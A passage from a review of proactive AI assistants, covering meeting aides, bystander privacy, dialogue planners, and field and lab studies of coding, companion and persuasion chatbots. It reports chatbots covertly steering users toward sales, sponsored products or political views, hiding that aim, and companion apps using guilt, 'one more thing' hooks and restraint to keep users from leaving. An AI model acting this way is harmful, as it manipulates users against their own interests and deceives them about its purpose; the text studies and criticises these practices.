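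Jarvis works from a copy of the document, split into numbered sentences, and a live transcript that records who said what and when. It also detects when people start and stop speaking. It then decides as follows:

1. A language model classifies each new turn. Three classes may call for a remark: an incorrect fact, a missing fact, and a claim wrongly attributed to the document. The other three do not: accurate discussion, unrelated talk, and questions the document cannot answer.
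2. At the same time, the model checks whether the participants have already fixed any problem it flagged earlier. Ordinary code then confirms that the correct answer appears in the last three turns.
3. A gate, also made of ordinary code, lets Jarvis speak only if the model has flagged the same problem twice and the group has not resolved it.
4. The model writes a remark based on the relevant sentences. If it cannot cite a sentence for a correction or an answer, Jarvis says nothing.
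5. Jarvis waits for two seconds of silence before speaking, and stops if somebody talks over it for half a second.

In one test conversation, a speaker said that people might still use certain household objects in 150 years. The number came up again in two more turns, and Jarvis then gave the document's figure, 200 years, and the page it was on. In another, a speaker misquoted a count of reviews as 207 but corrected it to 203 two turns later, so Jarvis stayed silent. The gate serves the same purpose as Horvitz's threshold, but it counts how often a problem recurs instead of estimating the probability that people want help.

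To test these decisions, Oh and colleagues needed conversations in which the right response was known, so they generated discussions of 180 research papers and planted 24 events in each. These included matched cases in which the speakers solved the problem themselves.

| Planted event | Right response | Number of events | What Jarvis did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that nobody answers | Answer it | 1,800 | Responded to 91% |
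| False claim that nobody corrects | Correct it | 720 | Responded to 77% |
| Question that a speaker answers | Stay silent | 720 | Stayed silent in 97% |
| False claim that the speakers correct | Stay silent | 720 | Stayed silent after the correction in 97% |

When Jarvis responded to an unanswered question or a false claim, 95% to 97% of its remarks were at least partly correct. Much of its restraint came from waiting. Without the gate and the check for corrections, Jarvis spoke first in 80% of the cases where speakers were about to correct themselves.

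Jarvis erred mostly by staying silent. It missed 335 events that called for a remark, and made an accurate but irrelevant remark on only 21. Of the 166 false claims it let pass, 117 were facts taken from a different paper. To catch these, Jarvis had to detect that the fact was absent from the paper it had, which proved harder than detecting an altered number. In 44 other cases, the gate waited for a second sign of the problem and never returned to it.

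The team then ran 14 live meetings with 23 participants. A researcher led each meeting and planted errors, and the participants added errors and questions of their own. The transcripts contained 223 occasions for a remark. Jarvis responded to 155, a participant dealt with 19 first, and 49 went unresolved. A group that took Jarvis's silence as confirmation would have accepted some false statements. Its remarks were more reliable than its silence. Only one of the 164 it prepared was wrong, and it never spoke that one. Another 21 repeated something a participant or Jarvis had already said.

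### Everybody hears a spoken remark

People can read a chat message later, or ignore it, while the conversation continues. A spoken remark takes up the whole group's time and, as Oh and colleagues point out, displaces whoever might have spoken next. In a meeting of six, a ten-second remark takes up a minute of people's combined time. By the time the displaced person can speak, the discussion may have moved on.

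Jarvis can reduce this problem by stopping when someone talks over it. In tests, it stopped 51 of the 54 times an experimenter did so, typically within half a second. RoboCafé's robot muted its microphone whenever it spoke, so customers could not interrupt it by talking.

Jarvis can also raise a virtual hand and wait for permission to speak. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Participants rated hand-raising as less intrusive, but they always tried it second, so familiarity may have affected their ratings. The group usually gave permission within seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted longer than 50 seconds. In ten cases, somebody stated the fact before Jarvis could.

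A remark can also embarrass the person it is about. One participant in the Jarvis study found repeated correction in front of others a little embarrassing. A robot's spoken reminder to take a prescription would reveal more, because any visitor in the room would learn about the medicine.

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, tested a way for a robot to keep remarks private from bystanders. Forty people took a short Japanese lesson from a robot tutor. Partway through, a stranger or acquaintance working for the researchers came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then made two scripted jokes at the learner's expense, one about their pronunciation and one about their handwriting. It spoke the jokes aloud to half the learners. With the other half, it looked around, turned its body and screen away from the bystander, spoke a brief cue to get the learner's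 attention, and silently showed the same words on its screen.

Learners who received the silent version rated the robot's awareness of privacy at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.4 among the other learners. They also rated it as more socially competent (4.9 against 3.5). Their average embarrassment was lower (2.8 against 3.9), but that difference was not statistically significant, and a study of this size could reliably detect only large effects. Turning the screen away hid the words, but the bystander could still watch the learner struggle. Some learners objected to the jokes themselves, a problem that privacy does not address. The researchers did not measure how much the bystander could actually hear or read.

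### People who never agreed to take part

To keep the learner's feedback private, the tutor had to observe the bystander. It stored a temporary profile of the learner's face and pose, then scanned the room with its camera for anyone who did not match. Nilgar and colleagues processed the images on a local computer and deleted the profile after the lesson, but a bystander in an ordinary classroom might not have agreed to be observed.

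This conflict is hard to avoid when a robot speaks first. A reactive voice assistant can listen only for its wake word and discard the rest, but a system that decides when to speak must process what people do and say in case something calls for a remark. In the simulated discussions, about 256 of every 280 turns contained no planted event, yet Jarvis had to follow the whole conversation to find the turns that did. Language models also let a robot infer people's habits and relationships from the pictures and sound it collects, which Wang and colleagues call "semantic surveillance".

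*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) uses the term "incidentally copresent persons" for passers-by, observers and others who share a space with a robot. These people did not choose to use the robot and may not know what it records. In interviews about household robots for *Is it always watching?* (2025), about half the participants worried about sound and video being collected. One asked how much privacy a person gives up simply by being in the same room. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) identifies monitoring bystanders without their consent as a risk of social robots.

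Asking everyone for consent is rarely practical in a public place. *Walking with Robots* (2026) filmed cleaning robots at an airport, where hundreds of people passed the camera. It obtained permission from the airport authority and blurred faces in the published extracts. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) studied robotic benches that tried to engage passers-by. It asked interviewees for consent, but not people who happened to appear in the recordings, and it also blurred identifying features. Blurring protects people from being identified by later viewers of a video, but a robot that chooses whom to greet still has to detect them as they pass.

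RoboCafé's customers saw a consent screen, and anyone who refused recording could not order. The screen was shown only to the person placing the order, but companions were present at 68 of the 148 orders. Walking close enough to the counter could also start a recording with sound. Pineda and colleagues decided against face recognition because of concerns about consent and stored data. This limited the data the robot collected about people nearby, but it also meant the robot had to rely on email addresses, which often failed to identify returning customers.

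Consent is easier to arrange in an online meeting, where Jarvis appears in the participant list under its own name and shows when it is listening. Its designers treat joining the meeting as consent, as is usual with AI note-takers, but that consent is weak when someone's job requires them to attend. The group can refuse a particular remark when Jarvis raises its hand, but by then Jarvis has already listened to the discussion.

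## How do systems steer a conversation once it is open?

The main technique for steering is dialogue planning. A language model without a planner writes a reply that fits the conversation so far. A planner adds a target for the whole conversation and chooses each reply for its expected effect on reaching that target. At every turn, a typical system works through four steps:

1. It looks up the target, which may be a topic, a sale or a state of mind such as an intention to donate to charity.
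2. It estimates the user's present state from the conversation: what they believe, what they want and how receptive they are.
3. It picks a strategy, such as asking a question, making a suggestion or reassuring the user.
4. A language model words a reply that carries out the strategy.

Most methods choose from a fixed list of strategies, according to *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026). Some developers train only the part that chooses the strategy, because rewarding the language model for results can make its writing worse.

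Designers have built the planner in several ways. Some systems lead users to a hidden topic by planning a route through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts and concepts, so that each change of subject sounds natural. GDP-Zero (2023) uses a language model to simulate how the conversation might continue after different strategies, then chooses one based on the results. PPDPP (2023) trains a separate planner partly through practice conversations with a simulated user. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Training Against Soft Users* that simulated users often give in too easily, so a planner can score well in practice conversations and fail with anyone who resists.

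Their own method, MASP, trains the simulated user to resist as well. It describes the user's beliefs, desires and intentions in words, adds scores for receptivity, confidence and mood, and converts everything into a list of numbers, *z*. The developers write a description of the target state, *z*\*, in the same format. Leaving out some weights, progress at turn *t* is

*s*ₜ = (*z*ₜ − *z*₀) · (*z*\* − *z*₀) / |*z*\* − *z*₀|²

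where *z*₀ is the user's state at the start. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. Suppose the state consisted only of receptivity and confidence, starting at (0.2, 0.1) with a target of (0.9, 0.8). A user who moved to (0.4, 0.2) would have come about 21% of the way. MASP rewards the system for each increase in progress and penalises it for misjudging the user's state.

The target describes a receptive user who intends to donate in charity appeals, and a less distressed user with more constructive plans in emotional support. The same formula applies to both cases, and it does not account for whether the user knows the target or would agree with it.

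With the larger of two models tested, MASP persuaded 79% of resistant simulated users to donate, compared with 62% for a method that trained only the planner. In price negotiations with compliant simulated users, MASP succeeded 69% of the time on the ordinary measure, but only 7% on a stricter one that takes account of whether the simulated user behaved rationally. This suggests that many of the deals depended on the simulated customer giving in without good reason. These results come from conversations between programs, so they don't show how well MASP would persuade people.

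### One target, pursued openly and covertly

Suppose somebody asks a shop's chatbot which of two televisions is better for a bright room, and the shop has given the chatbot the target of selling a $120 extended warranty.

In the open version, the chatbot recommends the television with the less reflective screen. It then writes that the shop also sells a five-year warranty for $120 and asks whether the customer would like the details. The customer says no, and the chatbot returns to the televisions.

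In the covert version, the chatbot gives the same recommendation, then asks how long the customer's last television lasted. The question sounds like small talk, but the planner has estimated that this customer has no opinion about warranties and selected breakdowns as the first topic. The customer replies that the television failed after four years. The chatbot expresses sympathy and asks what the repair cost. If the repair was expensive, the planner switches from asking to reassuring, and the chatbot mentions that a warranty would prevent that worry. Everything the chatbot says may be true, but the customer never learns that it asked about the old television to sell the warranty.

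*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a similar contrast on 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks. Each participant used either a search page or a chatbot to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it had favoured. The last column gives the scores for those answers, counting people who had noticed nothing as zero.

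| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

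Putting sponsored books first had little effect in either format. The conversation itself influenced people's choices, but less so when the chatbot hid its attempt to persuade them, presumably because a chatbot that must not seem biased cannot push as hard. The covert chatbot still steered far more people than the search page did, and few of them could identify what it had promoted. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar in place of the book, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups.

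### Steering before the first message

A system can also influence the subject before the user types anything. Many chatbot apps show suggested questions on the opening screen. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, generates these suggestions for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. About 20% of the people who opened the product left without starting a conversation, and ByteDance wanted to reduce that share.

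IceBreaker proposes the subject and wording of a question, but it does not quite initiate the conversation, since the user has already opened the app and must tap a suggestion to start. If a log recorded only the resulting question, the question would look like the user's own idea.

IceBreaker begins with short summaries of the user's past conversations. A scoring model compares each summary with a profile of the user and estimates how likely the user is to return to the subject. The developers trained the model to distinguish subjects that people had returned to from those they had never raised again. IceBreaker keeps the summaries that score above a threshold, which is higher for more active users. In the paper's example, it kept summaries of a user's conversations about anime, costumes and AI, and discarded those about a weekend schedule and the translation of a Latin philosophy article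 as noise. Its suggestions included questions about this year's anime conventions and which character would be easiest for a beginner to dress up as.

A second model writes the suggestions. It first learned from examples by a larger language model, and the developers then trained it to prefer lists with a high value of

*V* = predicted engagement + λ · variety

where λ sets how much variety counts. Predicted engagement combines the chance that the user will respond to a suggestion with the number of conversations expected to follow. It does not include whether the conversation helped.

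The developers compared IceBreaker with the existing suggestions in a live test lasting more than a month. The proportion of suggestions that users tapped rose by 9.4%, but IceBreaker had little effect on whether people used the chatbot at all. The number of days on which they used it rose by only 0.18%, and the share of users who started a conversation rose by 0.13%, which would turn a share of 80% into about 80.1%. (The paper reports these gains per thousand, so its figures look ten times larger.) ByteDance nevertheless adopted IceBreaker, since small percentage gains are large in total across hundreds of millions of people.

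The software's suggestions also changed in subject, leaning more towards entertainment, psychology, and comics and games than the interests it had inferred would predict. Zheng and colleagues describe these subjects as easy to engage with. A person who mainly used the chatbot for translation could find it suggesting more and more about cartoons. Training on more recent data raised the engagement score further but reduced variety. The score has a similar problem to Copilot's acceptance data, where short fragments of code scored well because they were easy to accept.

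### Replies to a goodbye

Companion chatbots can also steer a conversation as it ends. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. A farewell signals that the person is about to leave while the software can still respond.

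The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and classified any they judged manipulative. They found such replies after 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and did not sell premium add-ons at the time.

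These replies came after only a few messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit cannot establish that the companies planned them, since a language model playing a clingy character might write such lines without being told to. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid them.

To measure the effects, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, among other things.

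| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: the user has left a question unanswered | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
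| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect: the character needs the user to stay | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments left it out. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did, but enjoyment did not explain this. Participants who received the hook were curious about what the chatbot had to add. For every tactic, anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which fits people typing a quick retort before leaving. Guilt did not explain the effects, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to form much of an attachment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply.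 In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the responses were polite, with one participant offering to come back after eight that evening.

The "one more thing" hook kept people in the conversation longest and did the company the least harm. It did not significantly raise their intention to quit or to criticise the app to others, while restraint, such as a grabbed arm, and neglect raised both sharply. A company that monitored only complaints would probably remove the restraint and keep the hook. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

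The experiments used one message for each tactic, so some of the differences between tactics may come from the wording. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye. Someone leaving to catch a train might be harder to delay, and someone who had talked to the same character every night for a year might be easier to delay.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A companion app's reply to a goodbye has an immediate aim, but a general assistant could try to change a person's opinions gradually over weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary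 chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

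This is good evidence that a chatbot that waits for an opportunity to persuade changes few minds about one policy in two months. It doesn't show that covert argument is weak when it happens, because the average covers everybody in the group, including people who seldom or never mentioned the policy. If a covert conversation worked as well as the open one, but only one user in eleven had one, the average shift would be about what the researchers found.

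The chatbot also used only the openings that users gave it. A system that starts conversations, which the experiment did not test, can make its own, for instance by putting a news story about the policy in a morning brief and asking what the user thinks of it. The user could still ignore the question, but the system would not have to wait for the subject to come up.

### Telling guidance from manipulation

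Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. Applying this distinction to a planned conversation means asking whose goal the steering serves, whether the system discloses it, and whether the user can easily decline.

A clarifying question is easy to justify because it serves the user's own request, its purpose is obvious, and the user can ignore it. A tutoring system that gives hints instead of answers withholds what the student wants at that moment, but it helps the student learn, which is why they came, and the student can see what it is doing and stop.

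Steering can serve somebody else's goal without being manipulative. The open offer of a warranty benefits the shop, but the customer knows this and can refuse with one word. Often the goals are mixed. IceBreaker may help a person who has only a vague idea of what to ask, while also bringing ByteDance more activity. What developers reward helps show whose goals a system serves, and IceBreaker's score counts taps and later conversations. This kind of benefit to the operator can also lower the threshold for speaking first.

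To weaken a chatbot's influence, disclosure has to reveal the purpose of the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, support rose by 6.3 points.

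Other disclosures have had less effect. The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment with two investment funds, one plainly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence. Revealing a chatbot's actual instructions may work better than a general notice that somebody has an interest, although the experiments also differed in subject and design.

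Covert steering is harder to decline because people cannot refuse an attempt they haven't noticed. In the covert warranty conversation, the customer is already worried by the time there is an offer to turn down. With the farewell tactics, the user has declined to continue, but the system tries to change that decision, so the user must refuse again, often while trying to be polite. Some laws prohibit certain manipulative techniques outright, but much of this steering would be hard to recognise from a single message.

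Users who suspect steering can sometimes stop it with a single sentence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chatbots whose operators had instructed them to favour sponsored products, and looked for short prompts that would let a non-technical user avoid those recommendations, such as asking for a table. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's models. However, only users who already suspect the advice have a reason to use such a prompt.

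## What do people gain and lose when an assistant speaks unasked?

The best measurements of unprompted help come from programming, because researchers can count how many automated tests a person's code passes and record how the person responds to each suggestion. Studies of voice assistants and phone messages rely more on what people say about their experience.

### Two experiments with student programmers

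In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students in the United States write Python code for 40 minutes, half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one that also made suggestions unasked. The proactive assistant showed suggestions when the student had been idle for five seconds, or immediately if the program produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore.

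Each student used one of three versions. The basic version waited at least 20 seconds between batches of suggestions. The second could also preview a change inside the student's code. The third, more persistent version waited only five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and had less guidance about what to suggest.

Students passed more tests with all three proactive versions than with the ordinary assistant. The gain was 18% with the basic version and about 12% with each of the others, though these estimates are too imprecise to rank the versions. Students' preferences differed far more. Of those who used the basic version, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant. The figure was 80% for the version that let students preview changes and 47% for the persistent version, which students called distracting and annoying. A company that looked only at test results would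 have had little reason to make the persistent version interrupt less.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first, because the proactive assistant could read the student's code, while the ordinary one could see only what the student typed or pasted into the chat. Some of the gain may have come from that access, which an assistant that waits could also be given.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by using the same language model and basic instructions for three versions of a programming assistant. Eighteen students each completed three programming tasks, one with each version. The first answered only on request. The second also sent messages and edited code unasked. The third did the same but showed where it was working, with its own cursor and a short status message, and could attach a conversation to a particular line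 of code.

| Measure | Answered only on request | Spoke and edited unasked | Spoke and edited unasked, with a visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Sense of disruption (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the assistant was doing (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students took in each response faster when the assistant was proactive, but they did not finish tasks significantly sooner. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average. Faster reading saves no time overall if students have more messages to read or have to recover a lost train of thought. Students also completed 50 of the 54 tasks, which left little room for improvement in the completion rate.

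The assistant also had a less visible drawback. Half the students came to rely on it and mainly reviewed its code. Some welcomed this, while others felt they understood the program less well and worried about maintaining it. A 30-minute task is too short to show whether that worry is justified.

### Which moments worked

The two proactive versions in Pu and colleagues' experiment stepped in 398 times. Students responded to or used the help 53% of the time and ignored or missed it 35% of the time. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look at the help, found it useless and dismissed or reversed it.

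The assistant did best just after a student finished a step. Students took up 73% of interventions that followed a large edit, such as pasting in several lines, and 67% of those that followed running the program. Finishing a block of code was a less useful trigger. The assistant often acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else, and students ignored about half of these messages.

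The researchers had expected a student who did nothing for 30 seconds to have attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking hard at those times. Chen and colleagues' assistant offered help after only five idle seconds, yet most students liked the basic version. This may be because a folded one-line summary is easier to ignore than a chat message or a sudden change to the code.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, found a similar pattern among 15 professional developers who worked on their own projects for five days. They used a proactive feature in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, the company that employs two of the researchers. The feature offered help at three points:

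| When the feature offered help | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit, when the developer had saved a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers who rejected an edit often already knew what they wanted, so a rejection was not a reliable sign that they needed more help. One said the offers of help felt like advertising. After a commit, developers were already thinking about whether their code was good enough to submit.

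However, opening an offer is a weak sign of its value. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Developers responded to code faster in conversations that the feature had started (45 seconds on average) than in those they had started themselves (101 seconds). This fits Pu and colleagues' result, but the developers may have chosen harder problems for the conversations they started.

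### Offering help and taking over

An assistant can lose trust by doing too much, and people who don't trust it may reject even useful help, as *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. In *Does It Affect You?* (2022), Kraus and colleagues compared four levels of proactivity in a robot tutor. At the lowest level, the robot only responded to the learner. At the higher levels, it notified the learner, made a suggestion or intervened.

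Learners trusted the robot less when it intervened than at any of the three lower levels of proactivity. During the experiment, trust rose significantly only when the robot made suggestions, and it fell when the robot intervened. Trust could therefore grow even when the robot spoke unasked, at least when the learner could still decide what to do.

In one condition, the robot used signs of confusion or frustration to decide when to help. With interventions, this timing gave learners more faith in the robot, an emotional part of trust, than the comparison timing did. With the other three levels, it gave them less. Overall trust still fell after interventions, probably because learners, even if glad of the help, thought less of the robot's competence and reliability.

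Developers who tried an early version of Kuo and colleagues' feature made a similar distinction. They found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, and they asked for a small notice they could accept first. They also wanted to inspect changes before the software put them into their code. The final version included both.

### What an assistant loses by waiting

An assistant that never interrupts can still fail its user. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer followed a software library's own guide and overlooked an error that could occur when the program loaded a file. Like the television buyer, the developer did not know there was anything to ask, but the unprompted review pointed out the error.

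*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind woman in Denmark, referred to as Laura, who had spilled liquid on her bed and wanted to know where it had stained the blanket. She pointed her phone's camera at the bed and asked ChatGPT's voice mode, which can process video. It told her the area looked clean and she was "good to go". Laura moved the phone, pushed some clothes aside, asked about another area and held the camera still for the answer. She went through this sequence four times, and ChatGPT never found the stain.

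She then called a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with helpers by video. The volunteer saw no stain at first either, and told Laura to move the camera back and put her hand on the blanket. The volunteer had Laura touch the camera and then the part of the bed directly beneath it, so that Laura could feel the spot the volunteer was looking at. The volunteer then asked her to move her hand to the right, and said "right there" when it reached the stain.

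ChatGPT volunteered none of this guidance. It did not ask for a better view, suggest a shared reference point or make use of what Laura could feel. It also did not comment when something new came into view, because it spoke only after she did. Laura had to decide where to point the camera, when to move it and when to ask again, although she could not see the picture.

Better answers could have prevented some of these failures, even if ChatGPT still spoke only when asked. It could have asked Laura to move the camera in any of its four replies, and it was too confident that the blanket was clean. But to say "right there" at the right moment, an assistant has to speak unasked, because Laura could not have known when to ask.

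The comparison involves one person and one blanket, and the volunteer had the advantage of helping after Laura had cleared away some of the clothes. Rudaz and colleagues chose the two episodes to illustrate practices they had seen in larger collections of recordings, and they do not estimate how often voice agents fail in this way. They also warn that an agent that speaks unasked directs what its user pays attention to. A blind user has fewer ways to check whether the agent has described the surroundings correctly or left out something more important. An unrequested warning about an approaching car is easier to defend than an unrequested comment on the state of someone's bedroom.

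### Messages over several weeks

A session of 20 or 30 minutes cannot show whether people will tire of an assistant's messages or learn to ignore them. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) argues more generally for longer studies, because people behave differently once a technology is no longer new. In its study, blind participants used a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. The paper notes that very few researchers have studied assistive robots this way.

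*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent field experiment on messages. A chatbot on the Chinese messaging app WeChat wrote to 233 students in Beijing once a week for five weeks about their electricity and hot water use. One group had to open a link and enter a code to read a text report. Another received the report as an image in the chat. The third received the image and suggestions that a language model had written for each student, based on their circumstances, recent consumption and earlier comments.

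Students who received personal suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room each day than those who received the text report, and their saving rate was 18 percentage points higher. Hot water savings were smaller and not statistically significant, and the image alone made no clear difference. These results come from meter readings, which are harder to inflate out of politeness than ratings, but the students reported the readings themselves.

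All three groups received messages, so the trial shows that the content mattered but not whether writing first was better than waiting for questions. It also provides little evidence about fatigue, because a weekly message is a light burden compared with the several a day that an assistant may send. The electricity analysis included only 169 of the 233 students, because the researchers excluded those with too many missing or invalid readings. The excluded students may have included some who had tired of the chatbot.

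*HiMe* (2026) describes a longer but much smaller study of a health assistant that sends reports based on wearable data. Nine people used it for two months and rated its proactive messages 4.56 out of 5 on average. They said the reports on sleep and recovery drew their attention back to data they had been overlooking. Their lowest rating, 4.00, was for how well the assistant's plans suited them, and a few complained that scheduled plans were slow to adapt when users' routines changed.

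A company that measures people's interest by the length of their messages may also wrongly conclude that it is fading. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used PAIR, a companion agent for emotional support, for 14 days. Their opening accounts of what was troubling them became about 3.4% shorter each day, which would make them more than a third shorter by the end. But people kept using PAIR about as often, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They may have learned how much they needed to write.

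The length of a study can change its result. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested a different kind of encouragement, in which AI showed people simulations of their future selves to help them keep up a fitness exercise. In a four-week comparison of 31 people, those who saw the simulations sustained their performance, but after two weeks their faster rate of improvement began to converge with the control group's.

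### Why acceptance can mislead

Steady acceptance of an assistant's offers may hide a loss of interest. Kuo and colleagues report that developers responded at about the same rate throughout the five days, and take this as a sign that repeated offers had not worn the developers out. But the number of machines on which people were actively using the feature fell from 18 to 8.

A steady average can hide falling interest when users leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8 of the 18 developers opened 70% of offers at first and the other 10 opened 38%, for an average of about 52%. If the less interested 10 then left, the average should rise to 70%. If it stayed at 52%, the remaining eight must have lost interest too. The real developers may not have divided this way, but a steady average cannot rule it out when more than half the users have left.

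Volunteers for these studies are also unusually receptive. Kuo and colleagues recruited from JetBrains' research panel and accepted only people who already used AI tools regularly. Four-fifths of the participants used them several times a day. The nine people in the *HiMe* study had chosen to join a trial of a health assistant. Their ratings are weak evidence of how someone would react to a phone that came with such an assistant already switched on.

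People may reply to an assistant just to be polite. Earlier experiments with companion apps found people answering politely even when a chatbot was manipulating them into staying. In *Designing for the Moment* (2026), researchers sent people prompts on WhatsApp for 14 days and asked them to type "Done" after each one-minute task. Anyone who had not responded within two hours received a reminder. Payment did not depend on the number of replies, which removed one reason to answer insincerely. Still, typing "Done" was the easiest way to avoid the reminder, and a log would record the task as completed even if the person had not done it. Only 12 of the 22 participants agreed to an interview afterwards, so the researchers heard least from those who may have tired of the prompts.

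Good wording can increase responses without making the messages more useful. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) reports that the proportion of people who click on notifications written from a template typically falls by 15% to 25% over 30 days. It cites a system whose AI-written messages kept engagement 18% higher than templates did after four weeks. It suggests that people learn to dismiss a familiar kind of notification before reading it, and that varied wording prevents this. This helps people if the notifications are useful, but otherwise they were right to dismiss them, and the new wording makes them read more unwanted messages.

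Developers who tried the early version of Kuo and colleagues' feature said they often rejected suggestions because they were moving to another task, so a dismissal does not always mean that the help was unwelcome.

### When speaking first has helped

*Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies, mostly set in homes and cars. The review found a clear benefit only in emergencies and safety-critical situations. Results elsewhere were mixed and hard to combine, because researchers measured different things and only seven studies compared a proactive assistant with a reactive one. Several studies asked people to judge imaginary situations, which shows what they expect to like, not how they would feel after a month of use.

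An emergency justifies an interruption only when the message is about the emergency. Zargham and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank nine situations in which a home assistant might speak up. People ranked speaking up in an emergency as the most useful and least intrusive, and stepping into a disagreement as the most intrusive. Mathis and colleagues (2023) tested unrelated remarks during an automated drive. People accepted them in most traffic conditions, but not when an emergency vehicle was approaching.

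Outside emergencies, people were more receptive when the assistant knew something they probably did not. Guo and colleagues (2021) found that people favoured an assistant that warned them of suspected payment fraud over one that waited. Völkel and colleagues (2021) asked people to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant, and the assistant spoke first in 8% of the conversations. The share rose to 27% when the user was playing loud music and had noise-sensitive neighbours. The low overall figure may partly reflect what people were used to, since most at the time knew only assistants that waited for a command.

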